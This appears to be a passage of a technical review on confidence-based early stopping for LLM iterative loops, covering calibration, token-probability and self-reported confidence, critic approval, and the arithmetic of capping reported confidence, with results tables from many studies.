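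Even a threshold τ that meets the condition can still stop some loops too early, because up to a fraction 1 − τ of the accepted answers can be wrong, and further work might have corrected any of them.

### Whether models update coherently

One consequence of the condition can be tested without knowing the right answers. If confidence in a fixed claim already reflects all the information so far, its next value should equal its current one on average. This is called the martingale property. If another pass would raise confidence on average, the current value should already be higher. The worked example fails this test because confidence averages 0.74 after a report of 0.9 and 0.66 after a report of 0.5.

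The test applies only to a fixed claim. If a loop rewrites its answer and the revisions usually improve it, it is reasonable to expect confidence in the latest draft to rise.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured how far models depart from this property. They gave six models forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. GPT-4o scored the belief expressed in each reasoning step from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line relating each change in belief to the belief before it. A coherent reasoner would have a slope of zero, while a positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further.

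The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject where one model reasoned alone. Independent random errors in the belief scores would push the slope below zero, so they can't explain the positive slopes. On forecasting questions, the slope averaged only 0.037 per step, but its effect can accumulate. If 0.5 is the balance point and the slope stays constant, a belief of 0.70 drifts to about 0.79 in ten steps without any new evidence. Forecasts also tended to be worse when the slope was further from zero. When a model debated a copy of itself on forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

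The models were mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and the scores came from a reader of the reasoning, not from self-reports. The scores also drifted upward, whereas extreme reports in the worked example tend to fall back. A loop could have both random highs in individual reports and a gradual rise underneath them.

Incoherence may be worst in the first few iterations, when most stopping decisions happen. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. Its average probabilities for the options shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. However, the model answered without reasoning, and stable probabilities can still be wrong.

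In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) studied a model that runs the same network layers up to eight times before choosing among options. Calibration improved until the third pass and then worsened, with expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.082 after three passes to 0.093 after eight. Confidence kept rising after the answers had settled. Accuracy also rose by 1.6 points between the third and eighth passes, so part of the increase in confidence was justified.

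Some evidence on newer models is more encouraging. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable base models update their beliefs more coherently. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, modern models computed the exact probabilities in an invented protein-classification task and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. With code, they could also approximate probabilities in cases that have no exact formula.

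That task had fixed probabilities linking each experiment to each type of protein. A model reviewing its own draft has no comparable probabilities. To update its confidence correctly after finding no fault, it would need the rate at which its reviews miss faults in wrong drafts, which it can't get from good arithmetic alone.

### When an early stop costs nothing

The case against early stopping assumes that further iterations improve answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested this on open models that revised an answer once without new evidence. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. It also lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 tests on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a causal reasoning benchmark. Two of his results show how differently the same early stop can turn out:

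| First answer, then revised answer | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 122 | 381 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 227 | 708 |
| Right, then right | 2,762 | 186 |
| Right, then wrong | 159 | 44 |

A loop that always stopped after the first answer would make 122 premature stops on BoolQ, yet it would end with 37 more right answers than a loop that always revised. On GSM8K, it would end with 337 fewer. The GSM8K result probably exaggerates the value of revision. Llama 3.1 8B got only 17% of the problems right at first, far below what it can do when it writes out its working, so the revision may have been its first chance to work through the problems.

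Yu and colleagues give an example in which stopping on wrong answers did little harm. On 500 varied reasoning questions from Big-Bench Hard, the model's first review confirmed a wrong answer 16% of the time. But a loop that ignored confirmations and always ran to the third draft scored 71.2%, compared with 74.0% for one that stopped at them. Continuing may have corrected some of the wrong answers, but it didn't raise overall accuracy.

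On competition math, the loop that could stop early raised accuracy from 26.2% for a single answer to 40.4%, so stopping every question after one answer would have been costly. (A first score of 26.2% is surprisingly low for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and some of the gain may come from answers the automatic marking failed to recognize the first time.)

More reasoning can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut chains of reasoning about images at every step and had models answer from each partial chain. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised average accuracy by nearly 10 points, but no controller could do this without knowing the right answer. Checking every step also gives lucky guesses many chances to count, much as repeated reports do in the worked example. Guessing can't fully explain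 the result, because the models lost right answers more often on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier.

Nguyen and colleagues stopped reasoning chains at random points and sampled eight answers at each to separate real drops in accuracy from random variation. The chance of a right answer fell from earlier points to later ones by an average of only 1.2 percentage points more than expected from random variation. For most of the stopping methods they tested, stopping before the model had a reliable answer caused more failures than continuing after it had one.

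A threshold therefore needs to stop the loop when continuing would help little and let it run otherwise. A threshold on token-probability confidence can partly do this. In 480 chains from an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on competition math, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues found that the average gain from continuing was large at low confidence and close to zero at high confidence.

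## What experiments show about confidence-based stopping

Most loops have to rely on the model's self-reported confidence instead of token probabilities, but few researchers have set a stopping threshold on that confidence and measured the resulting loss. Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test, on a loop they call EvoResearcher.

### A threshold that every first answer passed

In EvoResearcher, a model answers a question and then reviews its own answer. The review either returns the word CONFIRMED, which ends the loop, or supplies a revised answer. The loop makes at most three calls to the model. The threshold test used DeepSeek V4 Flash on 100 questions from Big-Bench Hard (BBH). In this test, the model also gave its confidence in each answer, and the loop skipped the review if that confidence was at least τ.

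| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Review only, no threshold | 76% | 2.06 |
| τ = 0.6 | 79% | 1.00 |
| τ = 0.7 | 81% | 1.00 |
| τ = 0.8 | 80% | 1.00 |
| τ = 0.9 | 77% | 1.00 |
| One answer, no loop | 81% | 1.00 |

The model's reported confidence in its first answer always met the threshold, at every threshold tested, so the loop always ended after one call. In the run with τ at 0.9, the model reported confidence of at least 0.9 for every answer, but 77% of the answers were right, so it was overconfident by at least 13 points on average.

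Stopping early did not measurably reduce accuracy. The last five rows describe almost the same procedure, so most of the spread from 77% to 81% is probably chance, and the loop's 76% is too close to that range to count as worse. In another session, the same model scored only 73% to 74% on the same questions with a single answer. The loop also added little on BBH. When Yu and colleagues varied the maximum number of calls from one to four, accuracy was 74%, 74%, 74% and 73%.

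They conclude that no threshold of 0.6 or higher is selective for this model, but they tested nothing between 0.9 and 1. If many of the reported confidences were 95, a threshold of 0.96 would have sent those answers to review. Asking for a confidence also seems to have shortened the answers, which averaged between 436 and 678 tokens in the four threshold runs, compared with 892 when the prompt did not ask for one.

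### The low starting score on MATH

The loop looks much more valuable on MATH, a set of competition problems. This table compares it with simpler ways of using extra calls, on 500 questions from each benchmark. The voting methods sample several separate answers and return the most common one.

| Method | BBH | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 73.8% | 93.6% | 26.2% |
| Vote of two | 74.2% | 96.0% | 32.4% |
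| Vote of three | 74.5% | 96.8% | 35.6% |
| Always three calls, ignoring CONFIRMED | 71.2% | 97.0% | 36.8% |
| Stop at CONFIRMED | 74.0% | 97.8% | 40.4% |

Yu and colleagues report no threshold test on MATH. If the model's first confidence reports were as high there as on BBH, stopping at a threshold would have left accuracy at 26.2% and lost the loop's entire 14.2-point gain. This is an inference, since the model may have reported less confidence on harder problems.

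The size of the loss also depends on whether 26.2% is a believable starting score. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, a model with only 7 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, scored 90.0% on a different 500-problem sample of the same benchmark. A 2026 model should not score so far below that. Qwen2.5-72B also started low in Yu and colleagues' test, at 31.6%, and rose to 43.2% with the loop. Low starting scores from two unrelated models suggest a problem with the prompts or the marking.

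The vote of two is the best clue. It shouldn't improve accuracy at all, because two matching answers leave the result unchanged and two different answers have no majority. Choosing either one would be right as often as a single answer, on average. But accuracy rose by 6.2 points. One explanation is that some answers were missing or unreadable, so the other answer won by default. If this happened at random to 24% of answers, the expected score would be:

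26.2% + 0.24 × 26.2% = 32.5%

This nearly matches the observed 32.4%, although chance and the slightly greater randomness used for the votes could also have contributed. Unreadable answers can't be the whole explanation, because only about 34% of the remaining answers would then be right. The marking program converted some mathematical notation before comparing answers, but it may still have rejected right answers written in other forms.

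A length limit could also have cut answers off. The single answers on MATH averaged 886 tokens, whereas the reasoning models tested in *Think Just Enough* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) averaged between 2,600 and 3,900 on such problems. A model that answers without long reasoning would also write less, so the short answers are only weak evidence of a limit.

Some of the gain on MATH therefore probably came from repairing formatting or finishing incomplete working rather than correcting mistakes. A developer whose software has the same faults would still lose those points by stopping after one answer, but fixing the faults would take fewer resources than running a loop. The gain on GSM8K is easier to trust because its answers are plain numbers. Always stopping after the first answer on GSM8K would have lowered the score by 4.2 points.

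### Approval by a critic

Without a threshold, EvoResearcher stops when the review returns CONFIRMED. Yu and colleagues compared the first review with the correct answers on 500 BBH questions:

| Result of the review | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIRMED | 68% | 16% |
| Revision proposed | 6% | 10% |

The critic approved 92% of the right answers (68 of every 74) and 62% of the wrong ones (16 of every 26). Approved answers were right 81% of the time, compared with 74% for all first answers. Used as a two-level confidence score, the critic's verdict has an AUROC of about 0.65, which is weak, but the critic sent some answers back, which none of the tested thresholds did.

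Sending answers back for revision did little good on BBH. The critic proposed revisions for 16% of the answers, and most of those answers were wrong, yet the loop's final accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 73.8% for a single answer. The revisions must have spoiled about as many right answers as they fixed wrong ones, so a better stopping rule alone would not have helped much.

On MATH, 82% of the loops ended with an approval, but only 40.4% of all final answers were marked correct, so at least half of the approved answers were marked wrong. If the marking was faulty, some of those approvals were sound.

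Even so, the mistaken approvals don't seem to have lowered accuracy overall. Stopping at CONFIRMED scored higher than always making three calls on GSM8K, MATH and BBH, though the differences are small and could be due to chance.

### First exits at high token probability

There is more evidence on token-probability confidence, mostly from long chains of reasoning. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, 44% of answers were wrong when this confidence first passed 0.95. When the models kept reasoning, they corrected 42% of those wrong answers, so about 19% of all stops at that point would have been premature.

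The 44% is easier to interpret next to each model's usual error rate. This table gives the averages over five benchmarks for three of the five models.

| Model | Wrong at first exit | Wrong after full reasoning | Share of wrong exits that full reasoning corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 48.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| Nemotron 8B | 51.6% | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 38.5% | 18.3% | 57.4% |

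The 7B model would have made most of its first-exit errors even if it had kept reasoning. Qwen3-30B had the fewest wrong exits but lost the most by stopping, because it was best at correcting itself later. A threshold that does little harm to a weak model could therefore do more harm to its stronger successor.

These figures come from applying the rule to finished chains. DEER (Yang et al., 2025) uses a similar rule while the model is running. It prompts for a trial answer partway through the reasoning and stops if the probabilities of the answer's tokens are high enough. The next table compares its accuracy with that of full reasoning and two other methods.

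| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | Repeated answers | PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 58.0% | 57.9% | 35.1% | 60.2% |
| Nemotron 8B | 64.3% | 61.2% | 21.9% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.7% | 81.3% | 23.2% | 82.5% |

DEER nearly matched full reasoning on two of the three models, which seems inconsistent with so many premature exits. One likely reason is that DEER checks confidence less often. The analysis of finished chains checked it after every step, so a wrong answer could pass 0.95 by chance at many points. DEER checks it only at natural breaks in the reasoning, such as the word "Wait". It also has the model write a final answer after stopping, which may correct a wrong trial answer.

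Checking confidence also uses tokens, because the model has to generate a trial answer each time. DEER reduced token use by about 22% on DeepSeek-R1 7B and Qwen3-30B, but on Nemotron it used 31% more tokens than full reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, Nemotron used about four times as many tokens with DEER as without it.

### DEER on other tasks

Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues retested DEER on math, science and programming and found much larger losses.

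| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% | 49.8% | 55% |
| Nemotron 8B | 64.1% | 48.7% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 60.8% | 53.1% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.4% | 69.9% | 3% |

Nearly all of Nemotron's loss came from programming. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, fell from 89.7% to 47.1%, while the model used 86% fewer tokens. Its scores on the math and science benchmarks each fell by less than three points. Qwen3-4B lost accuracy on math too, including a drop from 59.2% to 40.4% on the 2025 AIME problems. With gpt-oss-20b, the rule almost never stopped the reasoning on math or science, so it had almost no effect on accuracy or token use there.

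The size of the loss also seems to depend on the implementation. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues found that DEER cut Nemotron's score from 44.2% to 17.4%. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, the same model's score fell only from 60.2% to 52.6%. Both teams ran DEER as a comparison for their own methods, so neither had much reason to tune it for programming. Without testing it separately, a builder still can't assume that a confidence rule that works on math will also work on code.

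### Stopping on repeated answers

A controller can also stop when successive trial answers agree. Answer Convergence, the method in the "Repeated answers" column above, saved 82% to 91% of the tokens but lost most of the accuracy. Qwen3-30B solved 83% of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 with full reasoning, but none of them with this rule.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* helps explain the collapse with an analysis of finished chains. When a model first gave the same trial answer three times in a row, 64% of those answers were wrong, and full reasoning would have corrected 55% of the wrong ones. Stopping at that point would therefore have been premature about 35% of the time, nearly twice the rate for the confidence rule.

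Agreement between successive trial answers is much weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples. Trial answers from one chain share nearly all of their reasoning, so an early mistake affects all of them. A model may also repeat its first guess while still working through a calculation that will lead to a different answer.

In tests of DeepSeek-R1 7B on two hard benchmarks, no setting saved many tokens without a high rate of wrong exits. The tests used confidence thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 and required between one and eight matching answers before stopping.

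### Waiting until the reasoning repeats itself

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* proposes PUMA, a method that adds a test of whether the model is still making progress. PUMA splits the reasoning into steps of roughly a paragraph or more. A small separate model, trained on pairs of new and repetitive steps, turns each step into a list of numbers, which PUMA compares with the previous step's list. If the two are similar enough, PUMA marks the step as redundant and prompts the reasoning model for a trial answer.

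It stops only after two such steps that meet all of these conditions:

- The first trial answer has a token-probability confidence above 0.98.
- The second trial answer is the same.
- Confidence has not fallen by more than 0.03 between them.

PUMA also has a fallback for long, repetitive chains. After 50 steps, it stops if the model writes several redundant steps in a row and the best confidence so far is above 0.8. Most of these fallback exits were on questions that full reasoning would also have answered wrongly, so they mainly save tokens that would not have led to a correct answer.

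PUMA used 26% fewer tokens on average across five models and kept accuracy about the same. The small accuracy gains in the table above are less convincing than they look, because the average gives each benchmark equal weight and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. DeepSeek-R1 7B gained 2.2 points, of which 2.0 came from solving the equivalent of three more AIME 2024 problems. Its accuracy fell slightly on the two largest benchmarks.

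The researchers also removed one part of PUMA at a time, again with DeepSeek-R1 7B:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full PUMA | 60.2% | 36% |
| No redundancy test | 56.1% | 46% |
| No check for matching answers | 57.3% | 38% |
| No confidence threshold | 53.7% | 55% |
| No fallback | 59.2% | 23% |

Removing the confidence threshold from PUMA hurt performance the most, so token-probability confidence was useful as one condition among several. Without the redundancy test, PUMA checked for an answer after every step. It made 3.3 times as many checks and scored 4.1 points lower, perhaps because more confidence values passed the threshold by chance.

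### Self-reports during reasoning

Kim and colleagues provide the best case for self-reports. They had models rate their confidence while reasoning, using ten phrases from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%). Whenever the model wrote "Wait", the software inserted the start of a confidence label, which the model had to complete before continuing. If the model chose "Almost certain", the software ended the reasoning and asked for the final answer. If the model generated the end marker at a lower confidence, the software replaced the marker with "Wait" so that the reasoning continued.

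The instructions told the model to report high confidence only after it had explored the problem thoroughly and looked for errors.

| Model | Full reasoning | Stop at "Almost certain" | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 76.8%, 9,260 tokens | 79.2%, 7,512 tokens | 77.5%, 7,529 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3%, 8,148 tokens | 81.3%, 6,624 tokens | 78.8%, 5,630 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 66.8%, 7,057 tokens | 67.4%, 5,387 tokens | 68.2%, 5,778 tokens |

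The self-reports saved 19% to 24% of the tokens with no loss of average accuracy, and did about as well as DEER's token probabilities. As with PUMA, the accuracy gains depend heavily on small sets of problems. Most of QwQ-32B's gain came from the equivalent of three AIME 2024 problems.

A stopping rule may not need a very good signal to save a fifth of the tokens. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning after first reaching their eventual answer, so a rule could stop at many points in that stretch without changing the result. Kim and colleagues compared their rule with instructions to reason a little, a moderate amount or a lot. Their rule came close to the best of those settings with substantially fewer tokens.

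The confidence reports were still clustered near the top of the scale, and almost all the useful information was in the difference between the top two phrases. On AIME 2024, lowering the threshold by one phrase, to "Highly likely", cut QwQ-32B's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.0% and saved only 3% more tokens. Lowering it by another phrase changed little, and Kim and colleagues infer that most reports were already "Highly likely" or above.

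But these reports started below the ceiling, unlike DeepSeek V4 Flash's on BBH. With the highest threshold, the software asked the model for its confidence about 55 times per AIME problem, so the model must often have reported a value below the threshold before it stopped. The timing of the question may explain this. A model in the middle of its reasoning has not yet committed to an answer, and if Kumaran is right that reported confidence mostly follows commitment, the model should report lower confidence then than after it finishes an answer. The instruction to withhold high confidence until the reasoning was thorough may also have lowered the early reports. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

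The method worked less well on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Kim and colleagues asked it to report its confidence every 300 tokens on MATH problems, and its accuracy fell much more noticeably than the reasoning models' had. They suggest that its reports were less reliable and that interrupting it was more disruptive, because it has no separate reasoning phase to draw on for an answer.

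### A loop that should stop at once

In some loops, further iterations make the answer worse, so even a confidence rule that looks good gives worse results than using no loop. Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) give an example in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*. A model with 4 billion parameters had to place a box around an object described in words, such as a particular zebra. The software drew the box on the picture and showed it to the model, which could then correct it up to two times.

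They trained the model for this task in two stages and tested it after each. For the confidence rule, they asked the model whether the box was correct and measured its confidence as the token probability of "yes".

| Stopping rule | Accuracy after first stage | Accuracy after second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first box | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Stop when P(yes) is at least 0.5 | 69.3% | 75.6% |
| Stop when P(yes) is at least 0.9 | 66.7% | 74.7% |
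| Always use the last box | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Best box, chosen with the correct answer | 82.0% | 82.0% |

Raising the threshold lowered accuracy because it caused more revisions. This model was underconfident, with an average P(yes) of about 0.40 even though most of its boxes were correct, so the rule sent many good boxes back for revision. P(yes) also correlated only weakly with how well the box matched the object (about 0.22).

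The last row shows that an ideal stopping rule could have gained little, because stopping at the first box was premature on at most 2.6% of the pictures. The revisions were the main problem, because the model barely used what the software showed it. Even when Tripathy and Krishnan replaced the model's box on the picture with the correct one, the next prediction hardly improved.

### Questioning a patient

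Iterations are more likely to help when each one brings in new information. For example, a medical system can question a patient until it is confident enough to give a diagnosis. *MediQ* (2024) includes prompts for such a system to report its confidence as a yes or no, a probability or a verbal rating before it decides whether to ask another question.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared four confidence measures in consultations with simulated patients. The system kept asking questions until its confidence passed a preset threshold.

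| Confidence measure | Average number of utterances | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement between samples | 18.0 | 30% |
| Self-report | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

The rule based on token probabilities stopped far too early, partly because medical terms are long. In one wrong diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity", the model gave the first word fragment, "Ant", a low probability, but once that was written, the remaining fragments had probabilities close to 1. Averaging the probabilities of all the fragments gave a confidence of 0.75.

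Loops that relied on self-reported confidence ran nearly five times as long, the opposite of what the BBH test would suggest. This may be because an incomplete patient history is an obvious reason for doubt, whereas a flawed argument can look complete. Ren and colleagues developed MedConf, which looks up the usual symptoms of the proposed disease, marks each one as present, missing or contradicted by the patient, and has the model base its confidence on that list. It matched the accuracy of the plain self-report with 29% fewer utterances.

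The comparison has weaknesses. The four measures use their scales differently, so the threshold affects how long each one continues. A higher threshold for token probabilities might have closed much of the gap. The test also seems to have been small. All the averages and percentages are consistent with 50 patients, which would make the difference between 24% and 36% six people.

### Searching the web

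The strongest result for self-reported confidence in a full loop comes from web search. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) gave agents questions from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find online. After each attempt, the agent stated an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. If the confidence was below the threshold τ, the agent started again from scratch, up to ten times. If no attempt reached τ, the controller returned the answer with the highest confidence.

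The agents' confidence reports were badly calibrated. When the agents reported confidence of 90 to 94, no model was right more than 53% of the time. But the reports separated right answers from wrong ones well. Accuracy was near zero when confidence was below 70, and more than twice the overall average when it was above 95.

Ou and colleagues therefore chose the threshold τ from data instead of taking the models' reported confidence at face value. They ran each model once on 500 questions with known answers from another dataset and picked the lowest threshold above which accuracy improved by a set percentage.

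| Method on BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 29.5% |
| Vote of ten attempts | 47.5% | 36.7% |
| Vote of ten, weighted by confidence | 52.2% | 38.7% |
| Restart until confidence reaches τ | 52.1% (3.76 attempts) | 41.3% (5.67 attempts) |

With gpt-oss-120b, the threshold matched the best vote with less than 40% of the attempts. It still missed many available correct answers, since at least one of ten attempts was right on 70.3% of the questions.

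This may have worked partly because the model starts again, so it doesn't carry over mistakes from the previous attempt or have to criticise its own draft. Another version gave each new attempt a summary of the previous one, which reduced gpt-oss-120b's accuracy to 48.7%. Ou and colleagues warn that such a summary can make the agent overconfident in an earlier wrong answer. Telling the agent not to repeat its rejected answers worked better, with an accuracy of 54.5%.

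One example shows why the choice of τ mattered. The agent had to identify a short film about a bullied high-school student. After 71 steps, it wrongly answered "Dead Kids" with a confidence of 82. A loop with Confluent's default threshold of 0.8 would have returned that answer. This controller rejected it, and the second attempt found the right film, "Lipstick", with a confidence of 96. In another example, the controller rejected a correct answer with a confidence of 92.

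## Capping the reported number

With a cap of k, the controller compares the threshold τ with

c' = min(c, k)

instead of the reported confidence c. High reports are what stop a loop too early, so limiting them seems like a natural fix. But when the controller compares one report with a fixed threshold, a constant cap either does nothing or switches the confidence rule off.

### One report and a fixed threshold

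If the cap k is at least the threshold τ, every loop stops at the same iteration as it would without the cap. A report of τ or more is still at least τ after the cap, and a report below τ is also below k, so it doesn't change. For example, with Confluent's default threshold of 0.8, a cap of 0.85 lowers a report of 0.95 to 0.85, and the loop still ends.

If the cap k is below the threshold τ, no report can reach τ, so the loop always runs to its limit T, as it would with no threshold. With a cap of 0.75, Confluent would run all ten of its default iterations on every question, which takes at least twenty model calls.

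A builder who gradually lowered the cap from 0.99 would see no change until it crossed τ, and then every loop would run to the limit. No setting in between stops on the good answers and continues on the doubtful ones. (If k equals τ, the outcome depends on whether the code tests for "at least τ" or "more than τ".)

A cap below τ can also change which answer the loop returns. The web-search agents that Ou and colleagues tested return the attempt with the highest confidence if none reaches τ. In the film example, the agent gave the wrong film a confidence of 82 and the right one 96. With a cap of 80, both would score 80, and the controller could not use confidence to select the right film.

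No published test seems to compare a stopping rule with and without a cap on self-reported confidence, so the case for or against a cap rests on arithmetic. The nearest experiment is in *ConfClip* (2025), which weights a model's training reward by its confidence and clips the result. Without the clip, the model soon produced only wrong answers. That is a good reason to limit a training reward, but it isn't evidence about when a loop should stop.

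### Combining reports

A cap can make a real difference when the controller combines several reports. Suppose an answer starts with even odds of being right, and three reports of 0.99 each count as independent evidence for it. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.01 = 99, so the combined odds are:

99³ = 970,299 to 1, or a probability of 0.999999

With a cap of 0.9, each report multiplies the odds by only 9:

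9³ = 729 to 1, or a probability of 0.9986

The result is still very high, but the controller now needs more reports to get there. Starting from even odds, the number of capped reports it needs is at least:

n = ln(τ / (1 − τ)) / ln(k / (1 − k))

For τ = 0.99 and k = 0.9, this gives 2.09, so the cap means the controller needs at least three reports, where a single report of 0.99 would otherwise have been enough.

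Reported confidence needs a cap below 100% because 100% corresponds to infinite odds, which no later doubt could reduce. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) describes a forecasting system that keeps probabilities at least one millionth away from 0 and 1 before correcting them, though these probabilities come from outside forecasts, not from a model's reports about itself. That limit keeps the odds finite but still allows almost a million to one. It would take seven independent reports of 0.1 to bring those odds below even, whereas a single report of 0.1 would cancel one capped at 0.9.

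The cap slows, but does not prevent, double counting when reports repeat one another. If the second and third reports only repeat a well-calibrated 0.9, the probability should stay at 0.9, but the controller raises it to 0.9986.

A cap of 0.9 is also far too high for saturated reports. In Dai and Wang's test, a report of 100 from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the chance of a right answer from 78% to 79%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.06. Three independent reports like that would raise the chance to only about 81%. The cap would have to be about 0.51 to give each report its measured weight in the even-odds calculation.

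### Chains of claims

When an answer depends on several claims, some systems multiply the confidences in those claims. With a cap of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.8, an answer with two claims can pass (0.9² = 0.81), but one with three cannot (0.9³ = 0.729). A loop checking a three-claim argument would therefore run to its limit however good the evidence was. Raising the cap to 0.95 allows four claims, and 0.99 allows 22. The cap limits an argument's length more than it tests its quality, and splitting one claim into two can make an answer fail.

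In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) use this kind of multiplication to judge whether an agent has completed a task. A model splits "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims that must all be true, and attaches evidence from the record of the agent's work. It then rates each claim in a separate call, and the system multiplies the ratings. King and colleagues treat the claims as independent, which they acknowledge is an approximation.

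The table compares this method with asking the same model, Qwen-3.8 27B, for one overall confidence.

| Tasks | ECE, one overall rating | ECE, product of ratings | AUROC, one overall rating | AUROC, product of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Business workflows | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Long tasks with specialised skills | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

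Calibration improved much more than ranking, so most of the benefit seems to come from lowering inflated numbers. Multiplying the ratings lowered them without a cap, and adding a cap could lower them too far. Five claims rated 0.95 have a product of 0.77, but capping each rating at 0.9 reduces the product to 0.59.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar explanation of why the product can help even when the claims are not independent. Ten claims rated 80% in a wrong answer have a product of 11%, which is closer to the truth than 80%. The paper also tries using the lowest rating instead of the product. A constant cap doesn't help with the lowest rating, because capping every report and taking the lowest gives the same result as capping the lowest report. The cap again either has no effect or keeps the loop from ever stopping.

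Of the cases here, a constant cap can improve the decision only when the rule uses an average. In the earlier example, ten claims at 95% had the same average as nine at 100% and one at 50%. With a cap of 90%, the averages become 90% and 86%, so a threshold of 88% would accept the first set and reject the second. Using the lowest rating separates the sets much more clearly, at 95% and 50%, without a cap.

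### Ties

A cap also discards information by giving different high reports the same value. In the earlier example, a model gives its seven right answers 95% and its three wrong answers 90%. A cap of 90% lowers its AUROC from 1.0 to 0.5. Its ECE improves slightly, from 0.235 to 0.20, so a builder who checked only calibration would think the cap had helped.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) describes two TruthfulQA answers from Qwen2.5-14B: a correct one with a reported confidence of 1.00, and a wrong one, about domestic-violence law, with 0.90. A correction fitted to known answers changed these confidences to 0.94 and 0.696, and a threshold of 0.702 then accepted the first answer and sent the second to a person. Capping the reports at 0.90 before the correction would have made them identical, and no correction or threshold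 could then have treated the two answers differently.

Shen proves that if a correction always gives a higher value to a higher report, any threshold on the corrected numbers accepts exactly the same answers as some threshold on the original ones. Such a correction can't change the available trade-offs between accepting more answers and making fewer errors. A cap changes every report above k to k, so it removes some of those trade-offs and adds none.

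This loss matters most when a model's useful information is near the top of the scale. Ou and colleagues' search agents were right more often when they reported above 95 than when they reported 90 to 94. A cap of 90 would have merged those groups, and the loop's success depended on telling them apart.

When reports are already equal, capping them loses less information, but it can't recover any distinction between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers for which it reported 100. Changing those reports to 79 makes their average match their accuracy but leaves them tied. A cap of 79 makes the same change and also merges every report from 80 to 99 into the group.

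Asking a model again can separate answers to which it first gave the same confidence. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 to be very cautious and to give most of its answers low confidence. On an object-counting task, about half of the answers it rated 100% under the ordinary prompt were right, compared with about 90% of those it rated 100% under the cautious prompt. AUROC rose by 29%. The models they tested are old, and newer ones may respond differently.

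Telling the model to use a lower maximum seems less useful. Dai and Wang tried a scale from 0 to 97, with 97 meaning absolute certainty. Metacognitive efficiency fell by about 0.02 in all six models, and up to 1.2% of reports were clearly outside the range. A builder who wants a firm limit has to apply it in the controller.

### Limits that depend on the situation

A cap can rise with the number of iterations, for instance from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold τ of 0.8, no loop can stop in the first two iterations, and from the third onwards the cap no longer affects stopping. It makes no difference whether the cap rises smoothly or in one jump. With one report per iteration and a fixed τ, the rising cap is just a more complicated way to write a minimum-step rule.

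A cap is more useful if it depends on evidence about the answer. Suppose a coding loop caps confidence at 0.7 until the program passes its tests, and the stopping threshold τ is 0.8. The loop stops only when the tests pass and the reported confidence is high enough. If the model always reports 0.95, the loop stops once the tests pass. The improvement comes from the tests, which the builder could require directly.

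Layerup, which sells AI agents to insurers, documents a rule of this kind in *Confidence Engine*. The agent's confidence score starts at 100 and loses points for problems such as conflicting documents. A score of 90 or more, for example, lets the agent resolve a case without mandatory human review. But if the agent can't evaluate an essential fact, the case goes to a senior underwriter whatever the score. The documentation includes no measurements of how well this works.

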